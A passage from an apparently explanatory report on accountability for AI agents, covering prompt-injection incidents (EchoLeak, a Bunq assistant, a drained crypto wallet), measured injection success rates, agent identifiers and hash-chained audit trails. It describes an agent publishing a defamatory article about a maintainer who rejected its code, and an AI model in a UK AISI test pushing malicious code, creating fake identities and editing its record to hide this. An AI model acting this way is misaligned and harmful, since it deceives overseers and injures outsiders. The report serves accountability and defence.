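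Microsoft, which is authorised to number flaws in its own products, reserved CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak in April 2025 and published the record on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, because Microsoft had changed Copilot on its own servers. According to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, Microsoft published the notice only for transparency.

The large advantage of repairing a hosted product this way is that no customer can forget to update, but customers cannot check the repair. The CVE record gives no version number for Copilot, so a company that wants to know whether the vulnerable version handled its files on a particular day has to ask Microsoft. Some of the catalogue's tools are also built on the assumption that old copies remain in use. In November 2026, 17 months after Microsoft announced the fix, an automated forecast attached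 to the record still put the chance of exploitation at about 7 per cent.

Researchers often set a deadline after which they will publish a flaw, so that the maker cannot delay a repair indefinitely. Google's Project Zero team usually allows 90 days. If Aim had done the same, it would have published around April, while Microsoft was still working on its first repair. Aim waited about five months, which Gruss considered very long for such a flaw. Gruss said the delay was partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of problem to them.

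Delaying disclosure protected Copilot's customers, but it left the makers of similar assistants uninformed, even though Aim believed the same technique might work on their products. A researcher who finds a flaw in an ordinary software library can look up which products use that library and warn their makers, but nobody has a list of the products affected by a weakness that nearly all language models share.

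Product makers can also consult a list of the main risks in applications built on language models, published by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which puts prompt injection at the top. The list is not law and assigns no liability, but it could be used in court as evidence that a company that ignored prompt injection could have foreseen the attack.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, divides the work in the most detail. Under this guidance, developers should build in points where a person can stop or approve an action. Vendors and operators should give each agent only the access it needs, increase its independence gradually and keep watching it. The agencies also want organisations to decide in advance who is legally accountable for an agent.

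They also recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. This is prudent, but it conflicts with how companies sell assistants such as Copilot, whose main attraction is that they can search everything a worker can. A customer that used such a product as advertised should bear little of the blame for ignoring the agencies' advice.

### Why a patch does not end the problem

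A CVE number identifies one flaw in one product, and a patch normally removes it. The EchoLeak fix closed the route Aim had found but did not give the model a way to tell an instruction from a quotation. Attackers can therefore try again with new wording or a different route. David C warns against relying on filters that block known phrases, because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

Similar attacks have since appeared in products from other companies. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test in which they sent €0.02 to a customer of Bunq, a Dutch bank. Text in the payment's description could make the bank's assistant show the customer a convincing phishing message, meaning one designed to trick someone into giving up money or passwords. Their firm sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in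 publicising them, but the difficulty is real because a bank has to display payment descriptions written by strangers. In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, traced all four attacks to the same flaw.

A new model can also be worse at resisting attacks than the one it replaces. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injections. Anthropic disclosed the decline, but under a reassuring headline. The analysis found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Deployers may therefore need to retest a product when the developer changes the model, even if the product was safe enough before.

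### Whether developers can eliminate the weakness

Official bodies and developers largely agree that they cannot promise a complete fix for prompt injection. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent it the way programmers can prevent SQL injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and says it is unlikely ever to be fully solved. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners expect controls on what an agent reads to "partially mitigate" the common risks.

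OpenAI tries to find attacks before criminals do. It trained a language model to attack its browser agent, rewarding the model when an attack succeeded, and then trained the agent to resist the attacks the model had found. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a malicious email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

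OpenAI also advises users to limit which accounts an agent can use, give it narrow tasks and read its confirmation requests carefully. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that comparing the problem to scams shifts responsibility onto users, when only OpenAI can provide a technical fix. The objection is fair when the agent acts without asking, as Copilot would have done in an EchoLeak attack. Confirmation requests are more useful before an agent makes a payment or sends an email, but people who approve dozens a day may stop reading them, much as recruiters followed biased recommendations.

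Developers have started to measure how often attacks succeed. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. Attackers who were allowed 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time against the model alone and 57.1 per cent with additional safeguards. The setting can therefore matter more than the model, and a success rate means little unless the developer states how many attempts the attacker had.

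Results for Opus 5 were much better by mid-2026. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time, compared with 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when Anthropic added one layer of defence that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and another that blocks dangerous actions. Without these layers, the success rate was 3.7 per cent.

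This is progress, but if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would mean the true rate could still be as high as 2.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Real attackers also study the defences and adapt. With a success rate of only 0.1 per cent, an attacker who emailed 100,000 people would compromise 100 of them.

Low measured rates are compatible with David C's pessimism, because he doubts that anyone can guarantee safety. He recommends limiting the damage with ordinary software, whose rules hold whatever an attacker writes. One such rule, which he credits to an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, limits a model's permissions to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Under that rule, Copilot could have summarised a stranger's email but not searched private files while doing so, because the stranger had no right to see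 them. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### A theft from a crypto wallet

Some attackers already use prompt injection to try to get money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments.

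The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes a successful attack in May 2026. The attacker sent a disguised message on the social network X that tricked two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, into transferring 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB, worth between $150,000 and $200,000, out of a wallet. The entry attributes the theft to how the AI interpreted the message, not to a fault in the cryptocurrency's own software.

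Anyone on X can write to Grok, so in one sense the attacker was a user misusing it. But the attacker had no right to the wallet, and to the wallet's owner this was an outsider's attack. Responsibility is harder to assign than for EchoLeak because two agents were involved. Grok's developer could argue that a chatbot only writes text, and Bankrbot's operator could argue that the bot followed a request from an account with permission to make transfers.

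The party that set the wallet's permissions was probably best placed to prevent the loss. It could have required a person to approve any transfer above, say, $500. That limit would have held regardless of how the attacker worded the message, as long as the agent could not change it. When researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten leading models, nine bypassed their users' policies and lifted the spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

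## Agents that harm outsiders: the Matplotlib and UK AI Security Institute incidents

A stranger tricked the two agents into emptying the crypto wallet. An agent can also harm outsiders without being tricked, while doing the job its operator gave it. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts. After a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published an article attacking him by name.

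### The rejected code and the article

The volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, described the incident in four posts on his blog, The Shamblog, which share the title *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. People download Matplotlib about 130 million times a month. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of the first post, Matplotlib's volunteers were struggling with a surge of poor code from AI agents and had adopted a rule that every new contribution must involve a person who understands the change.

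MJ Rathbun had picked a small speed improvement that the project had set aside for beginners. Shambaugh explains in his second post that he had spent longer describing the task than it would have taken to do it, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it. That effort is wasted if an agent does the task. The volunteers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they would not have accepted it from a person either.

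The agent answered the rejection with a link to its article and the advice "Judge the code, not the coder", which Willison quotes in his account of the incident. In the article, which was about 1,100 words long, the agent used Shambaugh's past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, called the rejection discrimination, and speculated that he felt threatened and insecure. It also included personal information from elsewhere on the internet and presented invented details as facts. The agent later published an apology but left the article online.

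Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to its article without reading his reply. The magazine *Ars Technica* then covered the story with quotations attributed to him that an AI tool had made up. It withdrew the piece, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. In his third post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh treats this as an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame and the magazine had a reputation to lose, neither of which was true of MJ Rathbun.

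### The search for the operator

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, the agent program that Nguyen and colleagues studied. Anyone can install OpenClaw on their own computer, so no company has a list of the people running it. On his blog, Shambaugh asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they preferred. To rule out impostors, he asked anyone who claimed to run the agent to send him a unique key and post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This is a sound way to check that someone controls an account, but it does not reveal who they are.

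Shambaugh wrote that there was "zero traceability" for such agents, which is slightly too strong. The agent's account and blog were on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and GitHub probably had an email address and connection records. In the US, a person can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a company to hand over such details. But that requires a lawyer, and the records may lead only to a throwaway address, so this option makes little practical difference to an unpaid volunteer.

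The operator came forward after six days but remained anonymous. In a statement reproduced in The Shamblog's fourth post, the operator described MJ Rathbun as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) so that it could not leak the operator's personal data, but these precautions did not protect anyone else.

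The Decoder also reports that the operator switched between models from several suppliers. Each supplier could see only the requests sent to its own model, so if one handled the code and another the article, neither would have had reason to connect them. Account monitoring like OpenAI's before the Tumbler Ridge shooting works poorly when an agent splits its activity between suppliers. Shambaugh also could not tell which supplier to complain to.

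Most of the operator's messages to the agent were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". After the article drew complaints, the operator told the agent to act more professionally and kept it running. Shambaugh eventually asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record.

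### The editable personality file

An OpenClaw agent gets its character from a text file called SOUL.md. The model remembers nothing between sessions, so the software gives it this file at the start of each one. Both the operator and the agent can edit the file. The default version encourages the agent to have opinions and be resourceful, and invites it to update the file as it learns who it is.

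MJ Rathbun's version called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to support free speech, not to back down when it was right, and not to let anyone bully it. It also told the agent not to be an "asshole" or leak private information.

Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained no jailbreak and no instruction to harm anybody. That makes the operator somewhat less clearly at fault than someone who had ordered the agent to be cruel. But the operator gave a blog to an agent that had been told never to back down, and did not read the article before the agent posted it. A public quarrel with a maintainer was fairly predictable.

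Nobody can establish who wrote the combative lines. Some contain spelling mistakes that suggest a person, while others resemble a model's prose. The operator claimed not to know when the line about standing firm was added to the file. If a person wrote it, the operator chose an aggressive agent; otherwise, the operator failed to check how the agent had changed. A dated copy of each version, with a note of who had changed it, would have shown who added the line.

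### Whether a person directed the attack

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the article without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

The best evidence is GitHub's public records, which show activity at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to the following Friday morning. The article appeared eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. The constant activity makes a lone human impostor very unlikely, since people have to sleep. It is much weaker evidence that nobody directed the agent, because the operator could have ordered the attack in one short message at any point.

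The agent's later conduct is better evidence of whether the operator ordered the article. The agent apologised and did not attack anyone else, whereas an operator who wanted to provoke people would probably have had it continue. The operator's writing also differs from the agent's, even in the shape of the apostrophes. However, this shows only who composed the sentences, and the operator could still have asked for the article.

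The operator's denial deserves little weight, because the operator is anonymous, cannot be questioned and has a reason to minimise their role. One sentence of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", although the context suggests that the operator left out the word "not". The personality file in the statement largely matches the one the agent published, but the operator could have controlled both. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but noted that prompting one to do it would also be trivial. Shambaugh's estimate seems reasonable on this evidence, but it comes from the person the agent attacked. The messages between the operator and the agent might settle the matter, but nobody outside has seen them.

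Shambaugh thinks it matters less than many people believe whether a person directed the attack. If someone did, the attack shows that agents make harassment easy, and if nobody did, it shows that agents may attack people who get in their way. The difference does matter for responsibility, though. An operator who ordered the article committed misuse and is effectively its author, while one who did not is responsible, at most, for carelessly letting an agent publish unread articles about real people.

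In either case, the strongest complaint against the operator is that they knew about the article once the agent reported the negative reaction, and could have taken it down, but left it online and the agent running for days.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In a second incident, the agents had a known operator, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI is a government research body that tests what advanced models can do before public release. In July 2026 it asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of this exercise with seven models. In ten of them, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet.

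In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, then created several false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone questioned the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

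Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (about 3 per cent). The other five models never did. These rates are rough because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others attempting the same task, and later agents found and used them.

The agents' activity began on 25 July, but AISI's security staff didn't notice it until 28 July, when data left a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The alert came from general network security monitoring, not from a system designed to watch the test. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI told GitHub, helped it remove what the agents had left behind, and contacted the people affected. As the operator, AISI gave these people information that Shambaugh had to ask strangers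 for.

Knowing who operates an agent does little to help outsiders if the operator doesn't disclose incidents. Willison quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents took over a German website in spring 2026 and used it as a noticeboard for other agents. According to Reuters, OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks without disclosing it.

### What replaying the test could establish

AISI had transcripts of the runs and knew the model, the instructions and the settings, so its researchers could recreate the scenario in a simulation and rerun it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

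This is much better evidence than anyone has about MJ Rathbun. It weakens the most obvious excuse for the model, that it did not know the people were real. Similar results in other companies' models suggest that the fault is not unique to Anthropic's training.

The replays are limited as evidence because their targets were simulated, while the targets in July were real, and this is the difference under investigation. A model that concluded in a replay that its targets were simulated was correct, even if it reasoned badly. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test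 explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the newer models may behave worse in real use than in the replays.

### Dividing responsibility between tester and developer

AISI made several choices that allowed the incident to happen. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities. Its instructions did not forbid the agents from acting against outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the task's wording also implied that the task could not be solved within the permitted limits. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

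One argument for holding the developer responsible is that Mythos 5 sometimes targeted real people even in runs where AISI's instructions were correct, so the faulty wording cannot be the whole explanation. AISI was also relying on the developer's alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as intended and respect limits. AISI says it had not been clear that models with such training needed these prohibitions.

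That reliance would be reasonable for an ordinary customer but is harder to defend for an institute whose purpose is to find out whether a model is dangerous. AISI (2026) accepts this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, writing that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. It has since tightened its network controls and introduced monitoring that can block an action during a test.

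If the maintainer had suffered a loss, AISI should have been the first to pay, because it controlled the internet connection and could have prevented the harm most easily. Making the developer pay for everything that happens in such a test would also discourage developers from giving testers unrestricted models, and the public would learn less about those models. The developer still has to explain why its model deceived a stranger, because other customers use models it trained in similar ways. Anthropic first responded by calling for a broader conversation about how to test such agents safely, as Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It later published an explanation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

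The tester bears more of the blame in a different set of tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during exercises built by one outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A model that acts on a false statement from its tester has a better excuse than Mythos 5 had. Anthropic missed one of the four cases when it first searched about 141,000 transcripts, and it later scanned about 481 million to look for others. Even an organisation with complete records may therefore not know what its agents have done.

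The Record noted that disclosures like these had raised questions about liability. No court has yet ruled on those questions in a case about a test, and an American maintainer who sued a British government body would also have to overcome state immunity.

### What an agent identifier contains

AISI's name was known because it chose to come forward. An agent identifier would record who is responsible for an agent before anything goes wrong. Alan Chan and colleagues describe this idea in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), comparing it to an identifier for a particular Boeing 747, which leads to information about that aircraft and others like it. Each instance of a system, such as one chat session or one running agent, would get its own identifier. The model's name is not enough, because thousands of operators can run the same model with different instructions and tools.

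The identifier can be a unique number. Someone who encounters the agent could use it to look up which system it is, whether it has passed any safety certification, what incidents it or similar systems have been involved in, and whom to contact to have it switched off. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses a further tool, identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a legally recognised person or company. The link need not be public, since a registrar could hold the operator's name and release it only under a legal order, just as a car's number plate does not display the owner's address.

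When an agent runs on a company's servers, that company can issue the agent's identifier, since it knows its customer and controls the software. MJ Rathbun ran on a machine that its operator controlled, so an independent registrar would have had to issue its identifier. Certificate authorities already play a similar role on the web. They vouch that a website's encryption key belongs to the holder of its address, and browsers check this automatically.

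Checking an agent would work in much the same way, using a digital signature. The operator's software creates a matching private and public key. The registrar checks the operator's identity and issues a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a particular agent. The agent's software signs each message with the private key, and anyone can use the public key to confirm that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the message. An impostor who copies the agent's number can't produce its signature without the private key, but someone who steals that key can impersonate the agent until the registrar cancels the certificate.

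### How an identifier would have worked in the Matplotlib case

Suppose GitHub had required a certificate for every account run by an agent. MJ Rathbun's operator would have had to prove their identity to a registrar before the agent could contribute any code. The registrar would have kept the operator's name and given the agent a certificate, and GitHub would have labelled the account as an agent's.

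When MJ Rathbun submitted its code, Matplotlib's software could have read the label and rejected the contribution under the project's rule, or asked for the person responsible. Shambaugh would not have needed to look for clues in the agent's profile. The agent might still have written its article, but its blog was also on GitHub, so the article would have carried the same identifier as the code.

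Shambaugh could then have sent a complaint through the registrar without knowing the operator's name. The registrar could have given the operator a day to respond and suspended the certificate if the operator did nothing. GitHub would then have stopped accepting posts from the agent. If Shambaugh had wanted compensation or a retraction, he could have asked a court to order the registrar to disclose the operator's name.

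The identifier would have had to belong to the agent as a whole, because the operator kept changing models. A separate record could show which model was in use at any time and which version of the personality file it had read. Without that record, Shambaugh could have used the identifier to find the operator, but not to tell whether the operator had ordered the attack. The identifier also would not have undone the first day's damage to his reputation.

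### Anonymity, cost and operators who do not register

Some operators have good reasons to hide their names. A dissident might use an agent to publish reports of police violence, and the police would want a registrar's list of operators. Sealing the names would protect operators only partly, since a government can compel a registrar to open its files and a hacker can steal them. Platforms could accept registrars in several countries, which would help the dissident but also help fraudsters find a lax one.

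Registration would also cost money and take effort, and much of the burden would fall on hobbyists and volunteer projects. The best response is to limit the requirement. According to *IDs for AI Systems*, identifiers are most warranted for systems that could have a large effect on the world, such as those that make payments or contact real people. An agent that writes to strangers and publishes articles about them needs an identifier, but one that sorts its operator's holiday photographs does not.

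The most serious difficulty is that some operators will not register. OpenClaw is open-source, so anyone can remove an identifier that its programmers build in. Platforms would struggle to enforce registration by refusing or restricting agents without certificates, because an agent without an identifier looks like a person and is harder to spot than a car without a number plate. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 created accounts under false identities, and platforms would not have applied a rule for agents to accounts that appeared to belong to people.

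Platforms could close this gap by asking users to prove that they are human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a trusted issuer confirm that someone is a real person, who can then prove this to a website without revealing their identity. This would limit how many false identities one agent could create, although people could still lend or sell their credentials. It would also make every human newcomer pass a check because of what agents do, which is a heavy burden for a site that depends on volunteers.

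Identifiers are therefore likely to work best on operators who are careless rather than malicious. MJ Rathbun's operator may well have been careless. The agent openly presented itself as an OpenClaw agent, and its operator might have registered it if GitHub had required that. A criminal would use a false name or pay someone else to register.

### What deployed agents disclose

Few agents offer anything like this. The 2025 edition of the *AI Agent Index*, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, documents 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with their developers. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that they disclose by default that they are AI. Only seven had published, stable technical details that let a website recognise their visits, and only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

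A website's operator can check ChatGPT Agent's signature to confirm that a request came through OpenAI's service. The signature doesn't identify the customer who gave the instruction, but the operator knows to ask OpenAI. For an agent running on somebody's own machine, a signature of this kind would show only that two messages were signed with the same key.

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an initiative on standards for agents, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how to identify agents and control what they may do. The paper discusses adapting the methods that companies already use to manage staff and software accounts. It concentrates on agents inside organisations, where an employer can refuse to connect an unregistered one. It is much harder to control an agent like MJ Rathbun, which belonged to a stranger and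 acted on a public website.

European law requires a more basic disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required developers to design systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Shambaugh already knew he was dealing with AI, but he lacked the name of a person, which the article does not require.

### California's AB 316 and what it leaves to prove

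Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If a maintainer in California does find the operator of an agent that has defamed her, the operator therefore cannot use the defence that the agent acted by itself.

MJ Rathbun itself made a version of the forbidden argument in a GitHub comment, writing that an operator can do little to correct an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and advised against relying on it. The comment is also factually wrong, because an operator can switch an agent off, take away its blog or require approval for each article before publication.

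AB 316 removes one defence but does not make anyone automatically liable. The maintainer must still prove defamation, including the operator's fault, which Walters failed to do against OpenAI. Much of MJ Rathbun's article consisted of insults and speculation about motives, which American courts usually treat as opinion. The invented details would be a better basis for a claim. AB 316 also does not treat an AI as its deployer's legal agent. If it did, the operator might have to answer for the article as if an employee had written it.

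The operator may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because the law expressly preserves evidence about foreseeability and causation. In practice, this argument may be hard to separate from the barred defence that the agent acted by itself. Claiming that nobody could have expected the agent to act as it did is close to what Matthias argued about the lift. A court would have to look at what the operator knew. After the publicity about MJ Rathbun, an operator who tells an agent never to back down and lets it publish without reading the output first will find it difficult to claim surprise.

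AB 316 also lets defendants present evidence of one another's fault, and the words "developed, modified, or used" could cover the operator, the programmers of OpenClaw and the supplier of the model. This could reduce what the maintainer collects, because in California negligence cases each defendant generally pays only its own share of non-financial harm, including injury to reputation. If a jury awarded her $50,000 for that harm and found the operator 80 per cent at fault, the other defendants would owe her $10,000 between them. To collect the remaining $40,000, she would have to identify the operator, and the operator would have to be able to pay.

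## Records of what a system did: the audit trail proposal

Without dated copies of MJ Rathbun's personality file, nobody could establish who had written its combative lines. Companies can lose track of their own systems in the same way. A bank may keep its chatbot's settings in one program, the test results in another and the approval to launch it in someone's email. After a complaint, the bank's staff may not be able to tell which version customers were using or who had approved it.

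*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes keeping all of this in one audit trail. The trail would cover a model's whole life, from collecting training data to repairing faults, and store people's decisions alongside the technical events.

### What goes into the trail

The organisation that trains the model makes the first entries. It records where the training data came from, which licences apply, how it filtered the data and which test results it relied on when it decided to release the model. A company that builds on the model then records the exact version it chose, where it got the model and which of its teams is responsible for it.

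If the company fine-tunes the model, meaning it trains the model further on its own data, it records which data it used and who permitted this. At launch, it records which version went live, when, for which customers, and with which instructions, settings and filters. It also records who may change or withdraw the system. Later entries cover regular checks, complaints, incidents and repairs.

Existing software tracks much of the technical detail but often leaves out who approved a change and why. Ojewale and colleagues therefore add three kinds of entry for people to write. An approval allows something, such as a launch. A waiver allows a departure from a normal safeguard, for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a statement that somebody vouches for, such as that a licence permits the planned use. Each entry names the person who decided and gives the reasons, any conditions, and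 the model or deployment it covers.

The technical entries come from emitters, which are small pieces of code attached to the programs that train, test and run the model. When a training run ends or a setting changes, the emitter sends an entry to an append-only store. People and programs can add entries to this store but cannot edit old ones unnoticed. An auditor uses a separate interface to search the store by model, dataset or deployment, put the events in order and export the relevant part. Each export can create an entry, so the trail also shows who examined what.

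A bank's audit trail usually depends on facts that only its suppliers know, and the suppliers may refuse to share their records. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a developer could publish a signed reference to an entry in its own trail and a few harmless details, such as the model's version number. An auditor could then confirm that the bank and the developer were describing the same model without seeing the developer's training data. This would work only if developers agreed to take part.

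### A complaint about a mortgage

In the proposal's imaginary case, a bank fine-tunes a developer's model on old customer service conversations and releases it as BankGPT, an assistant that explains mortgages and estimates what customers can afford. Months later, the bank's underwriters, who assess the risk of each loan, tell a customer who followed BankGPT's guidance that the recommended mortgage does not suit the customer's income. A loan officer passes the customer's complaint to the compliance department, which has to find out what happened.

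| The bank's question | Entries that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which version was this customer using? | Launches and rollouts, with dates and customer groups |
| Which instructions, settings and product information did it have? | Configuration changes |
| What had the bank trained it on, and how had it tested it? | Datasets, fine-tuning runs and evaluations |
| Who approved it, and for what? | Approvals and waivers |
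| Did anyone change it after the approval? | Configuration changes compared with approvals, by date |
| Why did it recommend this mortgage to this customer? | None |

Suppose the trail shows that a committee approved BankGPT in March for general questions about products, and that an engineer added the affordability estimates in April without asking for new approval. The bank has found a failure of its own without having to explain anything the model wrote, and the record of that failure would be valuable evidence in a negligence case. If the bank had approved every change based on relevant tests, the same trail would help it defend itself.

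The trail can't answer the last question because, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, it records the order of events, not their causes. The product information may have been out of date, the customer may have misstated their income, or the model may have given a poor answer by chance. The bank would still have to read its detailed logs and interview staff. But if the developer still offers the same version of the model, the bank could use the trail to set it up with the same settings and ask the question a few thousand times, which would at least show how often the bad advice appears.

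The trail may not contain the advice itself. To protect privacy, the design favours storing short summaries and digital fingerprints of conversations, with pointers to fuller logs that fewer people can open. If the bank has deleted the fuller logs, the trail can prove when a conversation took place but not what the assistant wrote. A customer who kept a copy could ask the bank to compare its fingerprint with the stored one. A match would be strong evidence that the copy is accurate, but a mismatch would prove little, because one extra space changes the fingerprint.

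Another of their examples is an assistant that drafts doctors' notes after a visit. A hospital notices that patients with abnormal test results have waited too long for follow-up appointments, and wants to know how often doctors accepted the drafts with hardly any changes. The framework calls for records that link a model's output to the decision it influenced. But the entries that Ojewale and colleagues list for this case would show whether the hospital required doctors to check the drafts, not whether they did. The hospital would have more need to know whether doctors did the checks, because recruiters in experiments readily followed biased recommendations.

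The customer has no access to the audit trail. The bank owns it, decides who may search it and may have good reasons to settle the complaint without consulting it. In Bovens's terms, the trail becomes a means of accountability only when a court or regulator can demand it.

### How a hash chain reveals later changes

A court will give the trail little weight if the bank could have rewritten it after the complaint. Ojewale and colleagues protect it with a hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed length called a hash, the digital fingerprint mentioned above. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing even a comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

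In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(event(i), h(i−1))

Here H is the hash function, event(i) is the content of entry number i, and h(i−1) is the hash of the previous entry. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses the fixed word "GENESIS" instead. Three entries from BankGPT's trail might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

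| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March: committee approves general product questions | GENESIS | a41c |
| 2 | 10 March: assistant goes live | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | 2 April: engineer adds affordability estimates | 7be2 | d093 |

After the complaint, a manager edits entry 1 so that the committee appears to have approved affordability estimates too. An auditor who recalculates the hash of entry 1 now gets, say, 5f90, which does not match the stored a41c. The manager could replace a41c with 5f90, but the software used a41c to calculate the hash of entry 2, so the mismatch would move to entry 2. Deleting entry 2 would not hide the edit, because entry 3 refers to its hash.

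However, a manager who controls the whole file can recalculate every hash from the edited entry onwards, and the forged chain would then pass every check. The calculation uses no secret, and an ordinary laptop could redo a million entries in seconds.

The defence is to give a copy of the latest hash to someone the bank does not control, such as a regulator or a public timestamping service. If an outsider has held d093 since 2 April, the forged chain will not match it. The outsider does not need to see the entries, so the bank can keep them confidential.

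An outside copy is also the only way to detect that somebody has removed the newest entries. If the manager deletes entry 3, the first two still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. That claim is too strong for the chain alone, although they also suggest outside timestamps. Even these protect only the entries that existed when the bank last sent a copy, so a bank that sends one every midnight could still rewrite the current day's entries.

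Hashes cannot reveal an event that never reached the store. If the engineer adds the affordability estimates through an administration page that has no emitter, the chain continues without a gap and passes every check. The chain also protects a false entry as fully as a true one. An auditor therefore needs other records to compare with the trail. For example, if the developer billed the bank for 10,000 requests in April and the trail contains 9,000, the auditor knows that about 1,000 are missing.

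### What the prototype tested

Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source program to show that the design could work. It has emitters for a common training tool and for web services, a command-line tool for recording approvals, and a checker that recalculates the chain and reports the first mismatch. An engineer can attach it to a training program with a few lines of code. The program shows that the parts fit together and that existing tools can supply many of the entries.

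They also conclude that the extra effort is modest, but they give no measurements of speed, storage or staff time. In their study, no bank or hospital used the program, and no auditor tried to resolve a real complaint with it. The program keeps its entries in an ordinary file, and whoever installs it is responsible for keeping them confidential. A busy system could generate millions of entries, and Ojewale and colleagues accept that auditors would need better tools to search them.

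The audit trail proposal calls for field experiments on whether people behave differently when a trail exists. A manager who has to sign an approval may read the test results more carefully, or may write a vaguer approval and discuss the risks by phone instead.

### Model cards, single decisions and training data

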